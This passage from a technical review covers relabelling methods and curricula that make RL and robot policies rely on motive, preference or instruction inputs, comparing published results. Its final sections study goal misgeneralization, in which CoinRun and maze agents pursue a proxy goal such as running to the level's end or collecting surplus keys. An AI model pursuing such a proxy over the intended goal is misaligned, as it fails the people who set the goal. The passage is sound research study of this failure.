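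They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. The target varied between episodes, so a policy that ignored it could not have performed this well.

Relabelling with reward machines is closer to relabelling drives, because the relabelled variable changes during the episode. A reward machine is a diagram of the stages of a task, with rules for which events move the agent from one stage to another and what reward each move earns. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. One input to the policy is the stage, which records whether the robot has the coffee yet.

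After every real step, the method generates one record for each possible stage of the task, looking up the reward the robot would have received in that stage and the stage it would have entered next. If the robot wanders into the office without coffee, ordinary learning treats this as a failed attempt to get coffee. In the added record for the stage where the robot is carrying coffee, the same movement completes the task, so the robot has already begun to learn the second half. In the same way, an agent that passes food while full could learn how much that food would be worth to it when hungry.

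*Reward Machines* proves that this method converges to the best policy when the algorithm stores its values in a table and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The proof assumes that the world responds the same way at every stage of the task, so it does not cover a robot that walks more slowly when carrying coffee. A reward machine also has a fixed number of stages, so it can't count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends the method to tasks that involve counting, which is closer to tracking an energy level that rises and falls with each meal.

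Generating a record for every motive value soon requires a lot of computation. Matthews and colleagues avoid most of it by using a network that receives only the observation and outputs a separate set of action values for each goal, so one pass through the network trains the values for every goal. In a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, this was 34% slower than learning about a single goal, but 264 times faster than relabelling every step 512 times.

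Such a network has no motive input to ignore, because the motive only selects which output to use. The outputs could still turn out nearly identical, but each one trains on the reward for its own goal at every step. The drawback is that the network has to produce outputs for all the goals when the agent needs only one. It did well on hard goals, such as those the agent seldom reached when pursuing them, but often did worse than ordinary networks on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues got their best results by using it as a teacher for a PPO policy, which they trained in the usual way with an added term that pulled it toward the teacher's choices. This also gives PPO indirect access to off-policy learning.

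The method needs a limited list of goals. A designer could divide hunger into ten bands and give each band its own output, but four drives with ten bands each would require 10,000 outputs, one for each combination.

### Drawing the new motive at random

For preference vectors, the simplest choice is to draw the new label independently of what happened. *PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) draws one random vector for each episode and also stores every step with several other random vectors.

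Basaklar and colleagues had a practical reason for relabelling preferences at random. A simulated robot that favors saving energy moves slowly and rarely falls, so its episodes last longer and fill more of the replay buffer than those of a robot that favors speed. Even if every preference is equally likely at the start of an episode, the buffer ends up with too many steps from cautious agents. Random relabelling evens this out. It also weakens the link between cautious preferences and the situations that cautious robots get into, although Basaklar and colleagues did not measure this effect.

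Basaklar and colleagues' agent achieved 6.1% more hypervolume than an earlier single-network method in Deep Sea Treasure and up to 78% more in a task about choosing fruit. On four of five simulated robots, it achieved higher hypervolume than methods that trained many separate policies. But the researchers also changed the learning rule and divided the preferences among parallel workers, so these results don't show how much the relabelling contributed.

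Abels and colleagues' Minecart experiment better isolates the effect of relabelling. Training on past preference weights as well as current ones helped when the weights stayed the same for long stretches, but made almost no difference when they drifted.

### Choosing the new motive from the outcome

Hindsight experience replay relabels recorded experience with what the agent achieved. This makes sense for goals, because a randomly drawn goal is usually one the agent didn't reach, so the relabelled step still earns no reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the labels. Situations from later in the same episode worked best, and situations drawn at random from the whole of training worked worst.

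Preference vectors and drives rarely have this problem. A step that earned some reward for speed has a nonzero weighted reward under almost any preference, and a meal changes the drive at any level of hunger. Labels from the outcome therefore help less here, and they have two drawbacks.

Relabelling can bias training when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a button sends the agent to one of ten rooms at random and locks it in. An agent that wants the third room will get there one time in ten by pressing the button. But if the designer relabels each press with the room it led to, every press looks like a success. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that hindsight experience replay overvalues this kind of action whatever the goal, and in their experiment an agent trained this way learned to choose the action every time. They also prove that the bias disappears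 when each action has only one possible result, as in many robot simulators, provided that the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by giving relabelled steps different weights in training, and reports higher success rates in a range of environments with chance outcomes.

Preference vectors can suffer from the same bias. Suppose an action produces food half the time and water the other half. The action is worth 0.5 to an agent that cares only about food. But if each record is labelled with the preference its outcome satisfied, every record labelled "only food" shows a reward of 1, and the action looks as good as one that always produces food. Drawing labels at random avoids this because the labels don't depend on the outcome.

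The second drawback is that outcome labels restore the correlation that relabelling was meant to remove, even in a deterministic environment. In the corridor, 1.5% of the agents that had moved three squares to the left were thirsty and had gone the wrong way. These conflict cases are the only records at that square in which going by position would be a mistake. If such an agent continues to the food, an outcome label changes its thirst to hunger. Every agent on its way to the food is then labelled hungry, and position predicts the motive perfectly.

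### Two studies of achieved preferences

For a preference vector, the outcome-based label is the trade-off the agent achieved. A robot that earned three times as much reward for speed as for jumping would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, whatever its user had asked for. Two papers from 2026 tested such labels on simulated robots and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from January, added relabelling to CAPQL, an off-policy algorithm that trains one policy for all preference vectors. The experiments used five runs of 300,000 steps on each of six robots. Relabelling raised hypervolume on five of the six and expected utility on four. Hypervolume fell only on halfcheetah, a running robot, from 8.72 million to 5.99 million, while expected utility there hardly changed.

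Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested how relabelling affects four algorithms, including CAPQL, on nine tasks in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent trained for 150,000 steps, with about 16 runs in most of the 36 combinations. They measured the change in average expected utility in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how much runs typically differ from one another. Relabelling lowered expected utility in 19 combinations, by as much as 4.03 standard deviations, raised it in one, and had no clear effect in 16.

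The next table compares CAPQL's results on the six robots that appear in both papers. The middle columns come from the January paper and the last from Bonin and colleagues.

| Robot | Expected utility without relabelling | Expected utility with it | Effect in the later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,371 | 2,943 | −3.48 |
| Walker | 1,056 | 1,321 | −2.16 |
| Halfcheetah | 1,617 | 1,603 | −0.63 |
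| Humanoid | 323 | 1,613 | +0.12 |
| Ant | 1,823 | 2,061 | +0.04 |
| Swimmer | 22.2 | 22.1 | −0.48 |

Bonin and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call preference coverage collapse. Early in training, for example, a hopping robot falls over after a few dozen steps. Whatever its user asked for, it achieves only the trade-off of a short shuffle forward. If all its records are labelled with that trade-off, the network trains on a small cluster of preferences and never learns the value of actions under other preferences. On the combinations where relabelling did harm, agents trained with it fell more than 10% short of the ordinary agent's utility for an average of 69% of preferences.

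They also ruled out several other explanations. Noisy labels were not the main problem, because using the less noisy total of later rewards recovered only 7% of the loss on the hopper. The networks predicted values more accurately for the relabelled preferences than for the requested ones in 34 of the 36 combinations, so they had learned the narrow cluster well. Early falls made the harm worse but were not necessary for it. When falls no longer ended the episode, the effect on the hopper shrank from −2.86 to −0.51, but relabelling severely harmed some agents on robots whose episodes never end early.

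Part of the harm in their first tests came from a simpler fault in the standard formula, which sets negative rewards to zero before turning them into weights. An objective whose reward is always negative, such as energy use, therefore never gets any weight. Correcting this changed the effect on the ant from −1.41 to +0.04. All their main results use the corrected formula.

### Why the results differ

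The most likely reason is how many of the originally requested preferences remained in the training data. Bonin and colleagues varied this for CAPQL on the hopper. Relabelling a quarter or half of the steps had no measurable effect on utility (+0.15 and +0.02 standard deviations). Relabelling three quarters lowered utility by 0.49 standard deviations, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.48. Their paper initially describes the relabelled steps as added to the originals, but this experiment makes sense only if the new labels replaced the old ones.

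The January method keeps the original steps, and relabelled steps make up 30 to 70% of each training sample, mostly within the range that the later study found harmless. Andrychowicz and colleagues had seen a milder version of the same pattern with goals. Adding four or eight relabelled copies of each step worked best, and adding more than eight made performance worse, which they attribute to the small share of original data left.

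The two papers also used different labels. The January method draws many of its labels at random from near the requested preference, regardless of the outcome. Its outcome labels use the episode's total reward, and the designer can blend them with the requested preference or reject those that fit the outcome poorly. The method's gains therefore show that a mixture of labels can help, but not that the achieved preferences were responsible. According to the paper, careless relabelling can harm learning when objectives conflict strongly.

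These differences could explain why one study found a lot of harm and the other found none. They don't fully explain the large gain on the humanoid, where Bonin and colleagues found no effect. The January agents trained for twice as long, and according to the January paper the humanoid's gains came late, so the shorter runs may have ended too soon to show them. However, Bonin and colleagues extended training to 400,000 steps on two tasks where the ordinary agent had not yet learned anything, and relabelling still made no difference there. Neither group tried the other's method, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

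Bonin and colleagues also tested a repair. They labelled each step with a weighted average of the requested preference (75%) and the achieved one (25%), instead of replacing the requested preference entirely. If a user asks for weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and the robot achieves 0.9 and 0.1, the new label is 0.375 and 0.625. With the same proportions used everywhere, the repair reversed the harm in 16 of the 19 combinations, and the original harm in the other three had been small. The share of preferences with a serious loss of utility fell from 69% to 6%. One combination that the original relabelling had not affected got worse, by 0.66 standard deviations.

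Mixing makes achieved preferences safe, but it has little advantage over random labels for decorrelating a motive, because the mixed label still leans toward whatever the agent did and so keeps some of the correlation. Bonin and colleagues separately tested what they call uniform relabelling, apparently with evenly drawn preferences. Its effect on the hopper was −0.15, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and on the swimmer it was +0.12. So random labels did no detectable harm on the robot where achieved labels did the most damage to CAPQL, though they brought no detectable gain in utility either.

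That doesn't rule out a gain in reliance. Neither paper ran a swap test, and expected utility can miss a difference in responsiveness, as it did with the Tetris agents. But the collapse that Bonin and colleagues describe suggests a loss of responsiveness, since relabelled agents offered an average of 1.9 distinct trade-offs instead of 2.6. A swap test could directly measure whether randomly relabelled agents respond more strongly than ordinary ones to preference vectors and drives.

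## Does relabelling work when the policy learns by imitation?

Relabelling works in reinforcement learning because the designer recomputes the reward. An imitation learner gets no reward and copies what the demonstrator did. If the designer changes the label on a recording of a hungry expert turning left from hunger to thirst, the policy learns to turn left when thirsty.

Relabelling the motive but keeping the old action weakens the link between them. Suppose the lamp at the junction is no guide and the expert always goes to what it needs, so its turn carries 1 bit of information about the motive. Suppose we then add one copy of each recording, with the same action but a new motive chosen by coin toss. Half the copies show the wrong turn for their new motive, so the expert turns left, towards food, in only 75% of the recordings labelled hungry, and the information falls to 0.19 bits. If we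 add four copies of each recording instead, it falls to 0.03 bits.

If the lamp always matches the motive, adding one copy of each recording with a randomly chosen motive raises the uncertainty about the motive, given the lamp, from 0 to 0.81 bits. But the recorded turns still follow the lamp, so the motive adds no information about which way to turn beyond what the lamp provides. A designer who checks only whether the observation still predicts the motive will miss this.

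Fang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with instructions. They fine-tuned the robot policy π0.5 while randomly deleting the instruction from some training examples and keeping the recorded actions. In one part of their conflict benchmark, the resulting policy touched the named object in 9.5% of trials and the original object in 89.3%, compared with 39.3% and 61.3% for the ordinary policy. Deleting an instruction is different from replacing it with a rival one, but the effect on training is similar, since the same action is correct whatever the label.

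A designer can safely change a label to describe what the demonstrator did. The label then matches the action, but relabelling adds no new actions for that scene. For the policy to rely on the motive, the data must include a different action for the same scene.

### Generating an action for each new instruction

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, supply the missing actions for robots that follow written instructions. Their method has four steps:

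1. Cut each recording into short stretches and label each with a simple command, such as "turn left" or "go forward". For a wheeled robot, a fixed rule works out the command from how sharply the robot turned and how far it went. The boundaries between stretches are the decision points.
2. At a decision point, show a vision-language model the camera image and what the robot did. Ask it for another instruction the robot could have followed there, and for the simple command that fits. Where the robot turned right toward a hallway, the model might suggest going left to a door.
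3. Give the image and the simple command to a smaller policy, trained on the labelled stretches, which generates the next few movements.
4. Train the final policy on both branches, the recorded one with its own instruction and the generated one with the new instruction.

The smaller policy in step 3 mostly avoids the problem of ignoring its commands because those commands come from the movements themselves, so "turn left" goes with a left turn whatever the camera shows.

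The generated branches have no camera images because nobody drove the robot to the door. Training therefore pairs each generated movement with an image from the original recording, so the final policy is never trained on images taken partway along a new branch.

The navigation recordings had no instructions, so Glossop and colleagues first had the vision-language model write some describing what each robot had done. They kept 16,000 recordings with 65,000 of these hindsight labels and added 86,000 generated stretches of movement, each eight steps long. For a robot arm, they started with 60,000 recordings that already had instructions and generated 500,000 new instructions with actions, about eight per recording.

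### A lower bound on the information

*LangForce*'s bound sets a ceiling on how much information an instruction and an action can share. Glossop and colleagues derive a floor. Write o for the image, ℓ for the instruction, a for the action and c for the simple command that describes the action. Then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ I(c; ℓ | o) = H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

The inequality holds because the command summarizes the action, so it can't contain more information about the instruction than the action does. The first term on the right is large when one scene comes with many different commands. The second is small when each instruction makes clear which command it requires. If left, right, forward and stop are equally common in a scene and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the floor is 2 bits. If a designer pairs every new instruction with the old action, the command never varies and the floor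 is 0.

To get from this bound to a better policy, Glossop and colleagues assume that a policy follows instructions better when the data contains more of this information. They call the link between their method and the two terms heuristic. The bound also requires the command to be recoverable from the action. In the generated branches, the command comes first and the smaller policy turns it into movement. If that policy receives "turn left" but drives straight on, the command doesn't describe the action, and the bound can fail.

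### What the robots did

Glossop and colleagues tested navigation with 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen area and a public park, with five trials of each. The comparison policy had the same design but was trained only on the hindsight labels.

| Type of instruction | Successes with hindsight labels only | Successes with generated branches added |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
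| Keep moving along or between things | 2 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Move relative to something, such as left of a pole | 14 of 45 | 17 of 45 |

The reported overall gain is 27 percentage points, but the individual trials add up to a gain of 33 points, from 23 successes in 135 to 68. Almost all of the gain comes from the first two types. In the third, the comparison policy passed a pillar on the requested side in all ten trials, five on the left and five on the right, while the policy with generated branches succeeded in two. A policy that ignored its instruction could hardly have passed on the correct side every time, so the comparison policy did use language in at least one place.

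The robot arm had six tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a pot, with other objects on the table as distractors. Glossop and colleagues report 35 successes in 60 trials with the generated data and 19 without, again a gain of 27 points. (The successes they list for each task with the generated data add up to 32, which would make the gain 22 points.) Much of the difference comes from the pot task, where the policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with the generated data and in none without. On a task with a plate, the policy trained without the generated data did better, with 8 successes to 4.

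Without distractors, the two policies did about equally well, with 35 and 32 successes out of 60. In these trials a policy can infer the task from the scene, so it needs skill but not the instruction. The similar results suggest that the generated data improved instruction following rather than general competence. The navigation trials alone can't show this.

The labels behind these results were rough. Eleven people judged 440 of the navigation labels, counting a label as correct only if it got the objects, the movement and the relation between them right. About 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the new instructions passed. Errors matter most when the instruction and the movement disagree. If there were two equally common commands and 30% of movements were paired with the wrong one, the lower bound on the information would drop from 1 bit to 0.12 bits. But the typical fault in the generated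 branches was a path likely to end in a collision, and such a path can still go in the direction the instruction named.

The robot had more trouble with moving obstacles. On six hallway tasks, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and 43% at night when a person walked in front of it. The robot often avoided the person and then failed to return to its task. Glossop and colleagues suggest that it reacted too slowly, at four decisions per second, or that it lacked images from the new branches. They did not run this test on the comparison policy, so the generated data may not have caused the drop.

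When a vision-language model chose the simple commands during the trial and the smaller policy carried them out, the robot succeeded in only 26 of 135 trials. This setup had similar components, although its vision-language model was older. A model that relabels has access to the whole recording, whereas a planner has to choose commands before the result is available. Another network, trained on the same generated data but without a pretrained vision-language model at its core, succeeded in 44 trials. That is fewer than 68 but nearly twice the 23 of the larger network trained without the generated branches. This is encouraging for drives, where pretraining gives no initial advantage.

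### Borrowing an action from another recording

There is no need to generate actions if someone has already demonstrated the right behavior elsewhere. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot arm placing cubes of four colors, always on a plate of the same color. The robot could therefore choose the plate by the cube's color and ignore the instruction. They then tested whether it could follow instructions for the 12 pairs with different colors.

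If the instruction changes to "blue cube, green plate", no recording shows the right movement for that image. Other recordings show the robot placing something on the green plate, but from a different position, so copying their movement would send the arm to the wrong place. Yang and colleagues' method, CRAFT, splits the network's internal signals into one part for the skill required now and another for what the camera shows. It combines the skill signal produced by the new instruction with the image signal from a recording of the green plate, and trains the network to output that recording's movement. The network therefore learns which skill the new instruction requires while each movement stays paired with its original image.

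On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 trials with mixed pairs after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 43 of 60 with CRAFT. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching pairs.

A simulation experiment shows that the old action is sometimes still correct after the instruction changes. If the robot is still reaching for the blue cube, changing which plate the instruction names shouldn't alter its movement yet. Training π0.5 only on such unchanged cases gave 0.4% success on mixed pairs, training only on cases where the skill changed gave 14.7%, and training on both gave 84.2%. The policy had to learn when a new instruction should change the current action and when it shouldn't. CRAFT requires recordings of every skill, in a fixed order, so it can't supply a behavior that nobody has demonstrated.

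Chen and colleagues instead address the same weakness by adding valid demonstrations in which one instruction requires different actions in visibly different scenes, so the policy can't learn a fixed routine for that instruction.

### Using the old action as a bad example

A mismatched label can also be useful if the training method treats it as a mistake. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) pairs recorded actions with the wrong instructions and trains a second network to distinguish these pairs from genuine ones. The policy then learns from the fixed recordings by reinforcement learning, with a reward that includes the second network's output and a score for how closely the policy's movements resemble an expert's.

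Some mismatched pairs are still correct, because two instructions can require the same movement. Kondoh and colleagues therefore leave out instructions that are too similar to the original. When they replace both the instruction and the action, they treat the result as unlabelled rather than wrong.

Averaged over the four parts of LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, success when the task changed was 25% for imitation alone, 31% for reinforcement learning without relabelling, and 41% for the full method. When the data that the policy learned to imitate was also relabelled, the average fell to 36%, although the effect varied between parts. Relabelling was more reliably helpful for the networks that judged actions than for the network that copied them.

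At the junction, the agent has only two possible turns, so learning that left is wrong when it is thirsty is enough to identify the correct one. But a robot arm has countless wrong movements, and ruling one out does little to narrow down which movement is right.

### Remedies that leave the demonstrations alone

Fang and colleagues' own remedy, counterfactual action guidance, works after training. At each step it computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

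a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Here a₁ is the action with the instruction, a₀ is the action without it, and ω is the guidance strength, which the designer sets. Suppose the robot would move its gripper 4 cm to the left without the instruction and 1 cm to the left with it. With ω = 1.5, guidance moves the gripper 0.5 cm to the right. If the two actions are identical, guidance changes nothing at any strength, so it can only amplify reliance that the policy already has.

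The action without the instruction can be predicted by the same policy given an empty instruction, or by a separate policy trained only on images. On Fang and colleagues' conflict benchmark, the first version raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT relied on its instruction far less, and the better version raised its success only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Each decision took about 1.6 times as long, the separate policy nearly doubled the memory needed, and applying the method too strongly made movements inaccurate.

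Guidance also helped when the robot had demonstrations of the new tasks. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each familiar task, then tested it on four others. With no demonstrations of those four, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials without guidance and 8 with it. With two demonstrations of each, it succeeded in 22 without guidance and 30 with it.

*LangForce* changes the training objective instead. The model runs twice on each example. The part that feeds the robot's movements receives only the image in one run, and both the image and the instruction in the other. The model learns to predict the recorded action in both runs. An extra term rewards internal signals that predict the instruction better than the image alone does. Average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa's household tasks. A real arm picking up vegetables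 improved from 59.2% to 80.8%.

The theory behind the extra term fits the method only loosely, because *LangForce* applies the term to signals from the image-only run, which in principle can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. The term still helped, as success in SimplerEnv fell to 61.3% without it. *LangForce* calls collecting ambiguous scenes the "long-term and fundamental solution".

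*APT*, by Xu and colleagues, first trains the action-producing part of the network without instructions. They reason that the network first learns all it can from the image, so when a second stage adds the instruction, only the instruction can reduce the remaining error. In their pick-and-place scenes, the random choice of target left plenty of error, and the method raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%. Where each scene has only one instruction, their bound implies that almost no error would remain, so the second stage would do little to make the network use the instruction.

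### Which remedy works best?

| Study | Change | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossop and colleagues | New instructions with generated actions | 27 navigation tasks, real robot | 17% | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | Actions borrowed from other recordings | Mixed color pairs, real robot | 15% | 72% |
| Kondoh and colleagues | Learned reward with mismatched pairs as bad examples | Changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO | 25% | 41% |
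| Fang and colleagues | Guidance after training | Conflict benchmark | 13% | 22% |
| *LangForce* | Extra training objective | SimplerEnv | 55% | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | First training stage without instructions | Unfamiliar objects | 56% | 84% |

We can't rank the methods by these gains because the tests differ. They range from instructions that conflict with a familiar scene to ordinary tasks in a new simulator, where better control of the arm would also raise the score. Even on the same benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 averaged 25% on the changed tasks in Kondoh and colleagues' experiments and less than 1% in Xu and colleagues'.

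Two teams each compared rival methods on the same tests. Yang and colleagues found that on mixed pairs, guidance reached 66.5% with π0.5 but only 4.9% with GR00T N1.7, while CRAFT reached 84.2% and 72.1%. Xu and colleagues reported averages on LIBERO-PRO of 27% for *APT*, 14% for *LangForce* and 11% for π0.5. *LangForce* did better than π0.5 when the task changed and worse when the objects moved, which they attribute to too much dependence on language. Each team had invented the method that won its comparison. Neither tested CAST, so it is still unknown how generated actions compare with a better training objective on the same robot.

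Remedies that leave the demonstrations unchanged share a limit. If the demonstrations show only one action per scene, they contain no evidence about what the robot should do in that scene under a different instruction. The policy has to learn the correct response from other scenes or, for instructions but not for drives, from its training before fine-tuning.

### Where correct actions for a drive could come from

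All of these experiments used instructions. To apply the same idea to a drive, a designer needs a source of correct actions for every motive value. In a simulator, the designer could get these by training one policy that is always hungry and another that is always thirsty. Neither policy takes the motive as an input, so there is no motive input for it to ignore. Starting from any recorded scene, the designer picks a motive at random, lets the matching policy act, and stores its actions with that motive as the label. Because the policy acts in the simulator, each new branch also includes images, which CAST's branches lack. The stored hunger level has to fall when the agent eats, as in any relabelled recording of a drive.

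Two specialists are not enough when the motive variable has graded levels. A planner that maximizes the homeostatic reward could find the best action at a hunger of 0.4 and at 0.6. The two actions will often be the same, and CRAFT's results suggest keeping those cases as well as the ones where the action changes. For a physical robot, a person could demonstrate what to do at a stated battery level, but each combination of scene and level would require a new demonstration.

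Relabelling is harder with an emotion value, because a fear of 0.6 has no correct action until someone defines one. A designer might decide that the robot should pass people at half a metre when its fear is 0 and at two metres when it is 1, with intermediate distances for the levels in between. A path planner could then produce a suitable route for any fear level the designer attached to a scene.

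## How many conflict cases are needed, and can a curriculum supply them?

Random motives, relabelled records and generated demonstrations all help by adding conflict cases to the training data. Since these cases can be expensive or unrealistic, a designer wants to know how few are enough.

Suppose the lamp at the junction matches the motive except in a fraction f of episodes, when its color is random. Half of those random colors are right by chance, so a policy that follows the lamp chooses wrongly in f/2 of all episodes. At f = 2%, its average reward is 0.99, only 0.01 less than that of a policy that follows the motive.

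Training can easily miss a difference that small. An agent that is still learning takes some actions at random. If these make a motive-reading policy turn the wrong way 2% of the time, it earns 0.98, less than a policy that follows the lamp without exploring. Many updates also contain no conflict cases. At f = 2%, a batch of 256 episodes includes 2.6 conflict cases on average, and 8% of batches include none. At f = 0.2%, 77% of batches include none.

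### A nearly optimal policy can pursue the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this point. They call each training situation a level. The true goal is the reward the designer intends, and a proxy goal is another reward that leads to much the same behavior in training. At the junction, the true goal is to reach whatever the agent needs, and the proxy goal is to go where the lamp points.

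A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is "C-distinguishing" if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return. Distinguishing levels, which correspond to conflict cases, make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

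The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. If α ≤ ε, some policy is good enough to be the result of training but, after deployment, pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best true return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε.

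For the lamp at f = 2%, α is 1%. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best reward could therefore produce the lamp-reading policy. If the lamp's color is random after deployment, β is 50% and the policy loses 0.5 per episode.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The proxy policy's average loss can also stay within ε even when α exceeds ε. For example, if conflict cases make up 5% of training and the proxy policy loses only 0.1 on each, its average loss is 0.005, which is within an ε of 0.01. Nobody knows ε in advance, so designers have to find out by experiment how many conflict cases a given agent needs.

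### Coins, cheese and keys

None of the experiments that varied the share of conflict cases gave the agent a motive variable. They separated a goal object from its usual position or from another object, so the agent could see both the correct cue and the misleading one. They are still relevant to the lamp because they measured how often a misleading cue has to fail before an agent stops following it.

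The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, always put the coin at the right-hand end in training. When they tested the agent with the coin placed at random, it avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure, and raising that percentage reduced it further.

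These success rates need a baseline, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) reran the experiment with the coin always at the end during training. The trained agent then got 59.13% of randomly placed coins, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got 55.50%. They suggest that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava.

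Another replication varied how far the coin could be from the end, instead of how often it moved. According to the website *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level would, in testing, go for the coin wherever it was.

A similar change was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

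Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the required share of conflict levels more systematically, using three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes. They tested shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. The table shows how agents performed when training levels came from a fixed random mix.

| Task | Shortcut | Effect of the shortcut in a conflict level | Share needed for the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
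| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | The mouse gets nothing if it stays there | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | The episode ends without reward | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect every key | The mouse opens chests later than it could | About 10% |

The mouse in the third task needs a key for each chest and earns a reward only for opening chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Conflict levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests. This task is the closest of the three to a drive, because the value of another key depends on how many the mouse already has. Langosco and colleagues had seen the same fault in an earlier version, where their agent went out of its way to collect surplus keys and occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

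### Why the thresholds differ

The total number of conflict cases doesn't explain the results. Agents in the corner task trained for 200 million steps in episodes of at most 128 steps, so with a 1% share they met more than 15,000 conflict levels and still learned to go to the corner. In CoinRun, 2% of the 100,000 training levels is only 2,000 levels, though the agent could play each one many times.

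How much reward each mistake loses probably matters more. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the discount factor was 0.999, so ten extra steps reduce the reward for the cheese by only 1%. When the cheese is close to the corner, a mouse can go to the corner first and lose almost nothing. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin and doesn't turn back loses the whole reward. This would explain why moving the coin a moderate distance worked better than moving the cheese. The size of the loss also fits the difference between the dish task, where a mistake ends the episode, and the keys task, where it mostly wastes time. It explains the corner task less well, since a mouse that stays in the corner also loses the whole reward.

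How easily the policy can detect the misleading cue matters too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a mouse that receives its maze as a stack of grids, with one grid for the cheese and, in the main experiment, six identical grids for the dish. With only one dish grid, agents trained on random levels were fairly robust even with very few conflict cases. Adding copies made these agents much more likely to follow the dish. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' findings on availability, and it suggests that training might need a larger share of conflict cases when a hunger level competes with a large, bright lamp.

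Longer training helps a little, as the theorem would suggest if more training brings the policy closer to the optimum. When 0.1% of levels in the dish task were conflict levels, agents gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, random sampling still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods described below did after 200 million.

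The closest evidence for actual motive variables is Bonin and colleagues' test of how many preferences can be relabelled before utility falls, but it doesn't show how many conflict cases are needed to make a policy rely on such variables.

### What a conflict case has to contain

A curriculum controls which situations the agent trains on and in what order. The simplest curriculum for getting a policy to rely on a motive variable mixes a fixed share of conflict cases into training from the start, as in the coin and maze experiments.

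For a policy to give the motive priority over the lamp, training has to include episodes in which the lamp is lit and misleading. Switching the lamp off in some episodes, so that only the motive indicates where to go, is not enough. A policy could still earn full reward in training by following the lamp whenever it is lit and using the motive only in the dark, and it would then go the wrong way when the lamp is wrong.

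Making the lamp harder to see has a similar weakness. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained image classifiers on photographs overlaid with textures. The texture acted as the lamp, and the object in the photograph was the correct cue. When the texture always matched the object's class, degrading the images during early training didn't help, because the degraded texture still predicted the class perfectly and the classifiers still learned to use it. They identified none of the objects correctly when texture and object disagreed.

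Running episodes for longer sometimes produces conflict cases. The *Goal Misgeneralization* website describes an agent that collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. After training in 25-step episodes, the agent kept collecting many extra shields in longer tests, even when no monsters were left. After training in 100-step episodes, which included a period when shields were useless, it switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone. Similarly, if every episode ends before an agent has eaten its fill, the agent gets no training in what to do next to food when it isn't hungry. Designers have to balance the need for these cases against the problem in the corridor, where longer episodes let position predict the motive.

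### Adding conflict cases late

A designer can also start with easy cases, where the lamp and the motive agree, and add conflict cases once the agent has learned to move around. But the agent may learn to follow the lamp first and then be unable to unlearn it.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training order on 207 people and on small neural networks. The task was to sort eight pictures of insects into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of them. The other two were exceptions, which a learner could identify only by also considering the other features. Everyone had 240 training trials and saw each insect equally often overall. Each network received the same sequence as one of the people.

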